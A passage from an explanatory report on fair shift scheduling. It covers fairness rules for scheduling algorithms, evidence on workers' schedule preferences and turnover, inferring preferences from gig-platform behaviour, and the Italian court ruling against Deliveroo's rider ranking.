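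This rule needs information that the shop has no record of. The formula for yes-or-no selections in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) uses both a person's starting level and the change that selection would bring. The designer must also decide separately how sales enter the rule. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) notes that the right value of α for an application is often not apparent in advance. The rule can also give odd results. At α = 1, a pair of workers who are both at 10 gets the same score as a pair with one at 1 and the other at 100. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, describe this kind of problem for every α of 1 or more.

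Prediction errors can make a fair rule unfair. Wang and Chen describe a model that underestimates how much a disadvantaged group benefits from a resource. A policy that equalises the predicted benefits then gives that group more than the true benefits justify. Similarly, if the scheduler wrongly put Chloe's burden at $40 when it is $20, the same as Ben's, equalising predicted burdens would give Ben two nights for each of hers.

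A designer can also apply alpha-fairness to people's expected outcomes before a lottery. In an example from *Fair Prophets* (2026), an item is worth 1 to one person and 2 to another. When α is very large, the best policy gives it to the first person with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3, so both have the same expected value. If Ana's burden from working a night were $10 and Ben's $20, a lottery that assigned her the night with probability 2/3 would equalise their expected burdens at about $6.67, although whoever was assigned it would still work the whole night.

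**Hard floors** are limits that no gain in sales can override, such as a minimum rest between shifts. The scheduler can enforce them using only the record of past hours it already has. If nobody may work more than three weekend nights in a row, Ana gets every fourth weekend night off, which reduces sales by an average of $10 per weekend. But the limit is the same whether or not she has a child. If she does, she still works three nights out of four, at a cost to her of $100 each.

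*Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes* (Tesfatsion, 1985) gives a theoretical reason for floors. When planners know people's basic needs but not their tastes, and can meet all the needs, the best rule under Lerner-style assumptions is to meet the needs first and divide the rest equally. Suppose four workers share ten free weekends, and two of them need three each because of custody arrangements. The scheduler sets aside those six and gives each worker one of the remaining four, so the two with custody arrangements get four each and the other two get one each.

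Tesfatsion found that needs must be met first, as a separate requirement. Otherwise, maximising expected welfare can leave someone with high needs with nothing, because meeting those needs uses up resources before it adds any measured welfare. The rule also fails when there isn't enough to meet everyone's needs, because it leaves everyone short even if it could have fully met some people's needs. A shop with half its staff off sick therefore needs to know which of its minimum requirements, other than the legal ones, it can relax.

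With **a cap on lost efficiency**, the scheduler finds the least burdensome schedule that keeps, say, 95% of the greatest possible sales. The near-tie rule in the previous section was a cap of this kind. A cap requires no λ, and it suits an employer because it limits in advance how much in sales can be lost to fairness.

The weakness of a cap on lost sales is that it ignores how much expected burden those losses avoid. In the shop, Ben's schedule loses 10.8% of sales. A 10% cap therefore keeps Ana on the night shift even if she certainly has a child, while an 11% cap moves her as soon as her expected burden is above Ben's. At p = 12%, the 11% cap gives up $40 of sales to avoid 80 cents of expected burden.

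Threshold rules set priorities by the size of the gap between people. In one rule for two people, the program helps the worse-off person while their levels are less than Δ dollars apart, and otherwise maximises the sum. If Ana is at $50 and Ben is at $120, Ana gets another night if Δ is $100, and Ben gets it if Δ is $20 and he would gain more from it. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, suggests that managers may be able to interpret Δ in a way they can't interpret α. But this rule stops protecting the worse-off person once the gap is wide, which may be when a worker most needs protection. Chen and Hooker also describe the reverse, which maximises the sum until inequality becomes too great.

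For most shops, it makes sense to combine the simpler rules by setting floors first, then applying a λ to burdens that rise with each extra night, and finally adding a cap. The cap mainly guards against errors, such as an extra zero in somebody's burden, that could otherwise rearrange the whole schedule.

### Comparing one person's burden with another's

The dollar calculations so far assume that Ana's $100 and Ben's $20 are comparable measures of burden, but they may not be. Suppose two workers would suffer equally from a night shift. One has savings and would want $100 to work it, while the other is behind on the rent and would accept $40. A scheduler that minimises burden in dollars would give the shift to the worker who is behind on the rent.

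Measuring burdens in dollars understates the poorer worker's burden, because a dollar usually matters more to someone who has few of them. Asking what workers would pay to avoid the night makes this worse, because nobody can offer money they don't have. Raising λ doesn't help, since it multiplies both workers' burdens by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The scheduler could count each dollar of the poorer worker's burden 2.5 times, which would make the two burdens equal. But it would need information about rent, savings and a partner's income, which most people would rather not tell their employer.

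Another approach is to rescale each person's values so that they add up to 1, so nobody gains or loses by having larger numbers. *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) proposes this and gives an example with ten items that one person values at 1 each and another at a billion each. Without rescaling, maximising the sum of the two people's values gives everything to the second person, while maximising the lower of their two totals gives the first person all but one item.

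The method has weaker guarantees for chores than for goods, and in the shop it would remove the information needed to compare the workers' burdens. The night is the only shift that burdens anyone, so after rescaling, its burden is 1 for each worker. Ana's burden then equals Ben's whether hers was $10 or $100. The α = 1 rule has a related limitation because, as Chen and Hooker explain, its standard justification assumes that rescaling one person's figures makes no difference, which arguably rules out the comparisons that fairness requires.

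No method avoids the problem entirely. Dollars are still useful for comparing a worker's burden with the shop's sales, but they are less reliable for deciding between two workers whose incomes are very different. In those cases, the scheduler should give more weight to guaranteed minimums, equal shares and the reasons people give.

### What healthcare workers consider fair

Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues asked healthcare workers about this directly in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (2020). They interviewed three nurses from one retirement home, then ran an online study with 51 healthcare workers, nearly all in Germany.

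When asked what fairness in shift scheduling means, 25 of the 51 participants in the online study mentioned only equality, 11 mentioned only need, and 11 mentioned both. Nobody suggested that people should earn better shifts through past effort.

The answers changed when the participants judged specific conflicts. Each read 18 short scenarios in which they and a co-worker wanted the same day off. A person's claim could rest on need, such as a doctor's appointment; on equality, such as having had almost no wishes granted lately; or on merit, such as always standing in for sick colleagues. Participants rated the fairness of the result and of the process from 1 to 7. Decisions in favour of need averaged 5.06, against 4.57 for equality and 4.11 for merit. Decisions that overrode somebody's need scored lowest, at 4.07.

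The participants also gave higher ratings when the two colleagues settled the matter together (4.84) than when a computer decided (4.33). The evidence for this is weaker, because Uhde and colleagues report the difference as significant but their test statistic is 3.31, below the roughly 4.04 needed at the usual 5% level. The sample was also small and partly recruited through social media, and people may judge imaginary conflicts more generously than losing a day off themselves.

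Still, the pattern fits the theory quite well. Equal shares make sense when nobody knows who minds more, and differences in need become relevant once someone explains them. Uhde and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the software keeps general shares equal, colleagues settle specific conflicts by need, and a coin toss decides if they can't agree.

Deciding by need disadvantages people whose needs are less visible. One nurse in the interviews recalled colleagues saying that, as a young apprentice with no other obligations, she could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row. She objected to their assumption that she had no private life. A scheduler makes the same mistake if it enters zero wherever it has no record of a burden. It should enter an average burden for workers in that position until it learns more, so that people don't get extra nights just because they have never explained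 why they want them off.

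## What is known about the schedules workers want

When a scheduler has no record of a worker's preferences, it can start from evidence about other people. Researchers have measured how much pay people would give up for a better schedule, and how much people sell and whether they quit under different schedules.

### How much pay applicants would give up

Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, ran an experiment on real job applicants. They advertised call-centre work in 68 American metropolitan areas and asked about 7,000 applicants to choose between two positions. In the main comparisons, one was an ordinary Monday-to-Friday, 9-to-5 job. The other had different hours or conditions and paid a random amount more or less, up to $5 an hour.

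If half the applicants still choose the 9-to-5 job when it pays $3 an hour less, the typical applicant would give up about $3 an hour to avoid the alternative. Repeating the choice at many pay gaps shows how much that amount varies between people. About 14.5% of applicants chose a job that was worse in both pay and conditions. Since a careless applicant would pick the better job half the time by chance, Mas and Pallais concluded that more than a quarter were not paying attention. They corrected for this because careless answers look like extreme preferences.

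In one alternative, the employer chose the hours each week, including evenings and weekends but not nights, and gave one week's notice. Applicants would give up an average of $3.41 an hour, about 20% of their pay, to avoid this schedule. Almost 40% would refuse it even if it paid 25% more than the 9-to-5 job.

Further comparisons suggest that applicants disliked the hours themselves rather than the short notice. They disliked a job with the same range of hours just as much when its schedule never changed from week to week.

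| Schedule to avoid | Average pay given up per hour | The least averse quarter would give up at most | The most averse quarter would give up at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer sets hours each week | $3.41 | $1.63 | $5.20 |
| Irregular hours, same every week | $3.42 | −$0.05 | $6.89 |
| Thursday to Monday, 9 to 5 | $3.27 | $0.76 | $5.77 |
| Weekdays, noon to 8 pm | $2.39 | −$0.24 | $5.02 |
| Weekdays, 3 pm to 11 pm | $5.20 | $1.43 | $8.96 |

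The baseline is a 7 am to 3 pm shift in the last row and the 9-to-5 job in the others. A negative figure means the applicant would accept lower pay to get the unusual hours.

Notice may still matter. The first two averages each have a standard error of about 50 cents, so the experiment can't rule out that a stable week is worth a dollar an hour to workers. It also included no jobs with on-call shifts or less than a week's notice. *Unpredictable by design* cites a Shift Project finding that 66% of service-sector workers would prefer a more stable schedule. This fits the experiment, because people can prefer stability without being willing to give up much pay for it. For Ana, the experiment suggests that a month's notice of her Saturday nights would remove only a small part of the burden.

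Applicants to a call centre may differ from other workers, so Mas and Pallais also put hypothetical choices to a nationally representative sample. Respondents would give up 29% of their pay, on average, to avoid hours set by the employer. Those who already had such a job would give up 27%, on average, and a quarter of them would give up at least 43%. An employer therefore can't assume that people who work irregular hours took the job because they don't mind the hours.

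### What better schedules cost the employer

In the shop, every schedule that spares Ana the night loses sales. Other improvements may cost the employer nothing.

The best causal evidence comes from a randomised trial that Joan Williams, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues ran in 28 Gap clothing stores in 2015 and 2016. Nineteen of the stores adopted several measures to make schedules steadier. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* reports that productivity and profits rose. The stores also used fewer hours of labour, partly because staff kept to their schedules better and one person's lateness disrupted fewer colleagues. But the stores adopted the measures together, so the overall result doesn't show how much each one contributed, and the trial covered only one company.

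*Call to Duty* (Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou, 2021) compared two kinds of late schedule change, using about 1.4 million transactions from 25 restaurants in one chain. Managers sometimes asked servers to take an extra shift, usually two days ahead, and sometimes asked them to stay late the same day. According to Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*, bills were about 4.4% smaller when servers stayed late, apparently because they recommended extra or more expensive dishes less often. Extra shifts at short notice did not change the size of bills on average. These shifts lasted about six hours, compared with two and a half for staying late, so the additional income may have made up for the disruption.

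That average combines opposite effects, since extra shifts raised the bills of strong sellers by 4.3% and lowered those of weak sellers by 1.9%. Managers tend to add staff when the restaurant is busy, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers used a statistical method designed to remove that bias. Using a scheduling model, they estimate that relying less on same-day extensions could raise profit by up to 1%, in an industry where profit is typically 3% to 5% of sales.

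*The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (Lu, Du and Peng, 2024) uses records of 126 grocery cashiers processing more than 1.2 million shopping baskets. Business owners worry that consistent schedules would leave them less flexibility, but the researchers argue that such schedules need not reduce overall efficiency.

Sales are a poor measure of how much a shift burdens a worker. A server who needs the money may sell just as much on a shift that ruins the weekend. Even if Ana sold 4.4% less on nights she resented, the shop would lose about $7 of her $160, far less than the $40 it would lose by giving the night to Ben.

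Some governments require employers to pay workers for late schedule changes. Since San Francisco passed the first "fair workweek" law in 2015, eight other municipalities and one state have followed, according to Schneider and Harknett (2026). The Los Angeles law covers retailers with at least 300 employees worldwide and requires 14 days' notice of schedules. If the employer later moves a shift, it generally owes the worker an extra hour's pay. If it cuts the shift short, it owes half pay for the lost time. The employer also needs a worker's written consent to schedule an opening shift less than ten hours after a closing shift, and must pay time and a half for the second shift.

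*The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, by Kwon and Raman, studies this law by matching workers in Los Angeles with similar workers elsewhere. Its records come from seven retailers that all used the same AI scheduling tool. The tool usually produced schedules three to four weeks ahead, but managers could edit them afterwards. Before the law, a typical worker had only about 11 days' notice, counting from the last change to each shift. None of the retailers altered the tool because of the law, so Kwon and Raman attribute the effects they measured to managers' behaviour. Planning early therefore gives workers little certainty if managers keep revising the schedule.

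The city also raised its minimum wage three months after the law took effect, which makes it harder to isolate the law's effects. Kwon and Raman checked an earlier minimum-wage rise and found that it had not changed scheduling. They could not tell from their data whether workers received the extra pay they were due.

Workers may also respond to who appears to make a decision. In field experiments in Alibaba warehouses, Bai and colleagues had a machine give tasks to some workers and a person give them to others, although the same rule determined the assignments in both groups. Workers who got their tasks from the machine considered the process fairer and worked faster. The tasks were lists of products to collect, so the result may not apply to disputes about days off.

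Most of these studies concern notice and consistency, which employers can often improve while still covering busy hours. The hiring experiment suggests that people care more about which hours they work. That preference still conflicts with efficiency, because someone has to work unpopular shifts such as Saturday night.

### When colleagues have better schedules

In a July 2026 working paper, Paige Tsai, Ryan Buell and Chiara Farronato found that restaurant workers with worse schedules than their colleagues quit more often. According to Nordqvist, they first asked workers to evaluate schedules. Workers preferred consistent days and more days of work. They gave lower ratings to unusually long shifts, weekly hours that varied, and closing the restaurant one night and opening it the next morning. A scheduler that treats every shift as a burden would wrongly assume that these workers wanted fewer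 days.

The researchers then compared schedule quality with departures among front-of-house staff between December 2021 and November 2023. Workers with poor schedules had a predicted two-week departure rate of 5.10% when their colleagues had better schedules, and 2.61% when their colleagues' schedules were poor too. If those rates held for a year, about 74% of the first group and 50% of the second would leave.

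Part of this gap may have another cause, because strong sellers tended to get better schedules and were also less likely to leave. A worker with worse shifts than everyone else may leave because the manager already rates them poorly.

The researchers ran a separate randomised experiment to test the effect of comparison more directly. Participants who saw themselves at a disadvantage to colleagues considered the schedule less fair and were less inclined to stay. MakhanaMornings' *A better shift for one employee changes the comparison for everyone* (2026) points out that the schedules were hypothetical and that the experiment measured intentions, not resignations. The experiment makes a causal effect more plausible but does not show how large it is in a real restaurant.

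Restaurants that distributed good schedules more evenly had lower turnover but no detectable difference in sales or tips. Restaurants whose schedules were better on average had higher sales and tips. This may be because good schedules improve sales, or because managers give good schedules to people who already sell more.

In *Workplace Stratification of Scheduling Practices as a Source of Social Comparison*, Storer found that frontline workers who felt they had worse schedules than their coworkers were much less satisfied and more inclined to leave, but those who felt better treated than average were at most modestly more satisfied. If this holds in the shop, Ben's and Chloe's pleasure at avoiding the night doesn't make up for Ana's resentment at always working it.

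Bergman, David and Song (2021) provide stronger evidence in *I Quit* that schedules can cause people to leave, although they studied volatility, not comparison. They used data on home health nurses, whose schedules changed when coworkers took time off. A coworker's holiday probably has little to do with whether a nurse already wanted to quit, so these changes help separate the effect of the schedule from other causes. Nurses whose schedules became more volatile were substantially more likely to leave. Some doubt remains because a coworker's absence may also mean more work for everyone else.

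Rotating the night among all three workers loses the shop an average of $33 in sales per weekend, or $67 over two weeks. Suppose rotation lowered Ana's chance of leaving in each two-week period from 5.10% to 2.61% and did not change Ben's or Chloe's. By a rough calculation, rotation would then pay for itself if replacing Ana cost more than about $2,700.

*The Solution to Service-Worker Churn* (Gallino and Apaolaza, 2026) cites estimates that replacing a frontline worker costs 50% to 200% of a year's wages, which would usually be well above the break-even cost of $2,700. But if only a fifth of the difference in quitting is due to the schedule, the break-even cost rises to about $13,400. Ben and Chloe might also be more likely to quit once they have to work nights.

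### From group evidence to a starting probability

One estimate of p, the probability that Ana has a child, is 16%, which is about the share of people in Mas and Pallais's national survey who had a child under four. At that probability, Ana's expected burden is about $24.

This method relies on the example's assumption that parents strongly dislike working nights and nobody else minds. The survey suggests that parenthood and schedule preferences are much less closely linked. Women with children under four would give up 38% of their pay to avoid hours set by the employer, compared with 30% for other women, but that difference could be due to chance. Men with young children would give up slightly less than other men.

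It may be better to start from the burden itself. The closest match in the hiring experiment is the shift from 3 pm to 11 pm, which applicants would give up an average of $5.20 an hour to avoid. Over eight hours, that comes to $41.60. If Ana's burden has to be either $10 or $100, the matching p solves

10 + 90p = 41.60,

which gives about 35%. Mas and Pallais's fitted distribution gives a similar result. About 38% of applicants would have a burden above $55 for the shift, which is closer to $100 than to $10.

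At λ = 1, the threshold is 56%. Both estimates, 16% and 35%, are below it, so Ana stays on the night. At λ = 2, the threshold is 33%, so Ana works the night under the 16% estimate and Ben works it under the 35% estimate.

The 35% is also very uncertain. It comes from 192 applicants, and the 95% confidence interval for their average, about $1.80 to $8.60 an hour, corresponds to a p between 5% and 65%. The estimate also depends on wages. The jobs paid about $17 an hour in 2016, so $5.20 was 31% of pay. If the shop pays $25 and Ana would give up the same share, the shift costs her $61 and p is 57%, just enough to move her at λ = 1. The applicants were also judging a job with those hours five days a week, which may be easier or harder to arrange a life around than one Saturday night.

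The scheduler should therefore keep a range for p and build a schedule with the value at each end. The uncertainty matters for this decision only if the two schedules differ, and the scheduler should then tell the manager that the choice depends on a guess.

Evidence from the employer's own staff should gradually replace the published figure. One simple method is to treat the published figure as answers from a small number of imaginary workers. Suppose a chain counts 35% as 3.5 out of ten, then learns that the night would be very hard on six of 30 real employees. The new estimate is (3.5 + 6)/(10 + 30), or about 24%. A chain with little confidence in the published figure can use ten imaginary workers instead of a hundred, so that the real answers quickly outweigh it.

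Local evidence matters because workplaces differ. Gallino and Apaolaza analysed 280 million shifts at 20 American retail chains to find which features of schedules best predicted quitting. Short rests and long runs of workdays mattered most for part-time and newer staff, while fairness and consistency mattered more for full-time and longer-serving staff. At two of the chains, scheduling was almost unrelated to turnover. But quitting is an incomplete measure of how much schedules burden workers, since some people who hate their shifts can't afford to leave.

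In the hiring experiment, women would give up $4.27 an hour to avoid hours set by the employer, and men would give up $2.11. A scheduler that used this difference to give each sex its own p would assign men more nights because they are men, which American employment law generally forbids. It would also be wrong about many individuals, since preferences vary widely within each sex. Mas and Pallais found no consistent differences by age, ethnicity or education, so most of the other facts in a personnel file would help very little.

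### Why an average can mislead

Group evidence can show how unpopular a shift is, but not who minds it most. In the example, the scheduler has the burden of the night for Ben and Chloe, $20 each, but not for Ana. If it lacked theirs too, it would have to use $41.60 for all three. Every schedule would then have the same expected burden, and Ana would work every night, however high the worker weight. The scheduler needs either information about individuals or a rule for sharing nights.

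An average also hides how much such information is worth. Suppose 20 people each work one night a month. The night costs 18 of them $10 and the other two $100, so the average is $19 and the total is $380. If two of the 18 took over those two people's nights, at $10 each, the total would fall to $200. A scheduler that records $19 for everybody calculates $380 either way, so it has no basis for making the change.

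Mas and Pallais found a similar pattern when they offered applicants the freedom to choose their own days and times. The average applicant would give up only 48 cents an hour for it, and about 60% placed no value on it. But a quarter would give up at least 10% of their pay, so an employer could offer flexible jobs at lower wages and still fill some of them, an option it might dismiss if it looked only at the average.

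For a single choice between Ana and Ben, the expected burden is still the right number to use in the weighted formula. But the scheduler should store each worker's possible burdens and their probabilities, not just the average. A manager who sees "$10 or $100" in the record can tell that one fact about Ana could change the schedule, while "$41.60" looks like something the shop already knows.

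## Reading preferences from behaviour on gig platforms

Gig platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo offer people short jobs through an app. They record far more about each worker than the shop's scheduler has on Ana, including when the worker logs in, which jobs they accept or decline, and how long they stay. A preference inferred from choices like these is called a revealed preference.

A driver who logs in most weekday mornings and never on Saturday nights seems to prefer mornings. If the same driver declines a trip for $12 but accepts a similar one for $15, the driver seems to need between $12 and $15 to make up for the time, fuel and effort. A platform that observed enough of these choices could in principle estimate which options a worker prefers, and how strongly, without asking.

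### Estimating what an hour costs a driver

In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019) applied this reasoning to Uber drivers. They estimated each driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which the driver will work, and let it vary from hour to hour. If a driver works in an hour that is expected to pay $15 but stays home in an hour that is expected to pay $25, the driver's reservation wage must have been below $15 in the first hour and above $25 in the second.

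The working-paper version, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017), describes the method in detail. It covers 197,517 drivers in 20 American cities between September 2015 and April 2016. Uber supplied the data. One of the four researchers worked for Uber, and another had worked there and still held stock options, but the company had no right to influence the findings.

The researchers counted a driver as working in any hour that included at least ten minutes of carrying or collecting passengers. They then treated the reservation wage in each hour as a sum:

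usual level + weekly shock + daily shock + hourly shock.

A driver's usual reservation wage depends on the part of the week, such as weekday mornings or late nights at the weekend. Someone with an office job would have a high one during office hours. Shocks are changes that nobody could predict from the calendar. A child's illness might raise a parent's reservation wage for a day. The pattern of absences helps to separate weekly, daily and hourly shocks, because a driver with large weekly shocks often disappears for whole weeks, while one with large hourly shocks drops scattered hours.

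The records show only whether a driver's reservation wage was above or below the expected pay. A computer therefore draws possible reservation wages that agree with all of the driver's choices, uses them to estimate the driver's usual levels and the size of the shocks, and draws new reservation wages from those estimates. It repeats this cycle 10,000 times for each driver. The method works only if pay varies, because if every hour paid $20, the choices would not show how far above or below $20 a reservation wage was.

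For the median driver, the estimated hourly shock has a standard deviation of about $13, which is large relative to expected pay of around $20 an hour.

### What drivers gain from choosing their hours

A driver's surplus is her pay minus her reservation wage in the hours she works. Suppose an hour pays $20, and her reservation wage for it is equally likely to be $10 or $30. If she can decide at the last minute, she works only when it is $10, so she gains $10 half the time, or $5 on average. If she has to commit the week before, her average reservation wage is $20, the same as the pay, so she expects to gain nothing from the hour.

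Chen and colleagues made this calculation for every driver under Uber's system and under stricter ones with the same pay.

| When the driver chooses | Median hours a week | Median surplus a week |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 15.3 | $154 |
| At the start of each day | 7.1 | $49 |
| At the start of each week | 2.5 | $12 |
| Each day, but only whole eight-hour shifts | 3.1 | $19 |
| Once a month, with the same hours every week | 0 | $0 |

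The median driver earned about $330 a week, so the surplus under Uber's system was a large part of their earnings. The median driver would need 54% more pay to be equally well off if they had to choose their hours at the start of each day.

These figures come from a model in which drivers know the average pay for each hour in their city that week. When the researchers assumed cruder knowledge, the median surplus in a sample of 1,000 drivers fell from $160 to $127, but losing the hourly choice still removed about two-thirds of it. The stricter systems in the model also allow less flexibility than many real jobs, where an employee can usually call in sick.

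Another assumption is that drivers don't all want to stay at home at the same time. If they did, pay would rise because few people were driving, and it would look as though drivers ignored high pay. An earlier Uber experiment in Orange County, California, helped to check this. Uber offered a random group of drivers 10% more for three weeks, but because of restrictions on the offer, their pay rose by only about 2.3%. The model predicted their hours about as well as those of drivers without the offer, which is reassuring, although a 2.3% rise is a fairly weak test.

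The Uber drivers had also chosen a job with flexible hours, while the average call-centre applicant in Mas and Pallais's experiment placed little value on that flexibility. A shop therefore shouldn't apply the Uber figures to its own staff.

Even for Uber drivers, past behaviour only weakly predicts the next schedule. A driver who worked in a particular three-hour block one week had only a 47% chance of working in that block the following week.

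A harder problem for a scheduler is interpreting a low reservation wage. Chen and colleagues give an unexpected bill as an example of a shock that lowers it. Suppose a bill lowers a driver's reservation wage from $25 to $10, and the driver then works an hour for $20. In the model, the driver's surplus is $10. That is a reasonable measure of how much better off the driver is for being able to drive, which is what the researchers were asking. But it would be a bad measure of burden, because the bill hasn't made the hour any easier to work.

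### Why people accept work they don't want

This kind of need may be common. Chen and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve report that 47% of American households would struggle to cover an unexpected expense of $400. They also cite evidence from bank accounts suggesting that people do more platform work when their other earnings fall.

Workers may also accept a job because they fear the consequences of declining it. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, held a session with 15 British Uber drivers. One driver said that after two refusals he wondered whether the system had begun to ignore him, and concluded, "Oh I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". Whether or not Uber penalises refusals, a driver who believes it does will accept unwanted trips. Sometimes the penalty is explicit, as with the bonus in Orange County, which was only for drivers who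 accepted at least 90% of the trips they were offered.

According to *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021), Italian law forbids platforms from reducing a delivery rider's work opportunities because the rider declined a job. If riders trust this rule, the jobs they accept should be better evidence of their preferences.

A worker may also know too little about a job to judge it. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Binns and colleagues tested whether drivers' experience would still help them predict pay after the change. To estimate the best an experienced driver could do, they trained statistical models on more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance and time of day. A model trained on 2021 trips explained about 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. A model trained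 on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far less accurately than guessing the average.

Dynamic pricing may not be the whole explanation, because models trained on trips from 2016 and 2017 predicted 2023 pay fairly well. A model trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers could probably learn the new pattern in time. Until they do, their choices about when and where to work partly reflect outdated expectations about pay.

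A platform records responses only to the offers it makes. If it never offers a driver airport trips, it has no record of that driver accepting one. A scheduler that treats this as a lack of interest will keep sending those trips to other drivers.

### A rider who can't afford to decline

Suppose Farid and Grace deliver food for the same platform, which pays $50 for one late shift each night. They dislike the shift equally, and each would want $80 to work it if they had no bills to worry about. But Farid is $450 behind on his rent, so for now he will work it for anything above $40.

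The platform estimates how likely each rider is to accept, using a standard formula:

(acceptances + 1) / (offers + 2).

The scheduler offers the shift first to the rider with the higher estimate and tosses a coin if the estimates are equal. Both estimates start at 1/2. Suppose Grace wins the toss on the first night. She declines, and Farid accepts.

| After night | Late shifts Farid has worked | Estimate for Farid | Estimate for Grace |
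|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 33% |
| 5 | 5 | 86% | 33% |
| 9 | 9 | 91% | 33% |

From the second night on, Farid gets every offer first and accepts it, so the platform learns nothing more about Grace. After nine nights he has earned the $450 and paid his rent. On the tenth night he declines, but the platform's estimate of his chance of accepting falls only to 83%, so he still gets the next offer first. If he thinks that refusals will lose him other work, he may go back to accepting.

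Farid and Grace mind the late shift equally, but the records suggest that Farid would work it for less than $50 and that Grace would need more than $50. A scheduler that treats these amounts as the burden on each worker will tend to give the shift to Farid, and a higher worker weight makes that tendency stronger.

Lower pay makes the mistake worse. Suppose the platform cuts the rate to $45 because Farid seems so willing. He now needs ten late shifts to cover his rent instead of nine, so he accepts more of them, and the platform takes this as further evidence that he doesn't mind.

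A better test would offer Farid the late shift and a lunchtime shift of the same length, both for $50. He needs the money equally in either case, so his choice would show which shift he prefers. If he picks lunchtime, the platform could raise the pay for the late shift until he switches, which would give some idea of how strongly he prefers lunchtime. But a small premium may persuade him while he is behind on the rent, so it can't show that he minds late nights less than Grace does.

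Workers' choices are better evidence of which of two shifts one person prefers than of which of two people minds a shift more. The scheduler needs the second comparison to decide who should work the night shift.

### Sharing out work and pay

A platform can also try to treat workers fairly without estimating their preferences. Sühr and colleagues (2019) proposed sharing income among ride-hailing drivers in proportion to the time they are active. Only one driver can take each trip, so they judged fairness over many trips. If one driver has earned $150 in ten hours and another $250 in the same time, the system tends to favour the first when both could take the next passenger.

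The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) reports a test of the idea on data from 1,462 drivers in an Asian city. Optimising for drivers and customers together made drivers' incomes more equal and customers' waits shorter, because it happened to leave drivers in better positions for later requests. This result comes from one city's data, and other platforms may face a trade-off. *Uber Stable* (2024), which adapts the idea to a simpler matching problem, describes a conflict between sharing income fairly and maximising revenue while keeping drivers' journeys short.

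Equal pay for equal time has the advantage of needing only records of time and money, so it ignores how burdensome the work is. If Farid works late for $50 and Grace works an equally long lunchtime shift for $50, the rule makes no adjustment, even if Farid's shift is more of a burden. *HCRide* (2025) considers driver preferences as well as fairness to passengers in ride-hailing, but a system with that aim still needs some way to find out what drivers prefer.

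The rule also depends on what counts as active time. Suppose two drivers are each logged in for eight hours. One spends two hours on trips and earns $60, while the other spends six hours and earns $180. Both earn $30 for each hour on a trip, but the first makes $7.50 for each hour logged in and the second makes $22.50. If waiting time is ignored, the two drivers appear to be treated equally.

The measured fall in Uber drivers' pay depends on whether waiting time is counted. Binns and colleagues analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had used their legal right to obtain their own data. Uber counts the time spent on a trip or on the way to one. On that basis, average hourly pay fell by 3% after inflation in the year after dynamic pricing began, from £37.01 to £35.91. A British employment tribunal also counted time spent waiting for a request, and on that basis pay fell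 by 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06.

Uber's share of each fare also varied in ways the averages did not show. Its mean share stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half. It tended to take a larger share of the more expensive trips, on which drivers earned less per minute.

Among 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Binns and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in hours worked or experience. The drivers who earned more tended to accept slightly more of their offers. They may have earned more because they accepted more, or accepted more because Uber sent them better trips.

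The drivers had volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. Demand and the number of drivers also changed over the same period, and Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. The evidence on how Uber divided individual fares is firmer, because the researchers could attribute the new variation directly to the pricing system.

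### Deliveroo's ranking and the reasons for absence

Until November 2020, Deliveroo ranked its riders in Italy by their past behaviour and let higher-ranked riders book work first. According to Purificato, each week the riders with the highest scores could book sessions from 11 am, the next group from 3 pm and the rest from 5 pm. The later groups could choose only from the sessions that were left.

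The score had two parts, reliability and participation. Riders lost reliability points for not logging in within 15 minutes of the start of a booked session, unless they had cancelled at least 24 hours ahead. Participation measured how often a rider was available at the busiest times, 8 to 10 pm from Friday to Sunday.

If a platform scores riders and lets those with higher scores book first, their bookings would be a misleading guide to their preferences. A rider might book Friday evening only to protect a score. Another might fall ill one Friday, lose points, and then book unpopular sessions because the others were already taken. From the records, the second rider would seem to have started preferring those hours.

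Three trade unions took Deliveroo to court in Bologna, and on 31 December 2020 the court ruled that its booking system was discriminatory. Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale* quotes the court's objection that the ranking treated riders who missed a session for trivial reasons the same as riders who were on strike or ill.

The legal argument mainly concerned strikes. Italian law forbids indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Belief is a protected characteristic, and the court held that it includes support for a trade union. A rule that lowers everyone's score for a missed session looks neutral, but it penalises workers who miss one to strike.

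Deliveroo argued that a striking rider could log in and then make no deliveries. The court replied that the rider would first have to travel to the work area, which would defeat the purpose of staying away from work. The company also failed to provide evidence of how its ranking worked, although the law required it to disprove discrimination once the unions had presented facts suggesting it.

A witness said that Deliveroo could prevent a loss of points in two cases: when the system malfunctioned, and when a rider with consecutive shifts had an accident. The company could therefore take reasons into account when it chose to. The court ordered it to publish the decision and pay the unions €50,000. Deliveroo responded that the ruling concerned an optional booking system it no longer used (Lomas, 2021, *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*).

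The decision came from a court of first instance, and it doesn't require platforms to excuse every absence. But it shows the legal risk of treating a missed shift as a sign of unreliability regardless of the reason.

### What European platforms may find out

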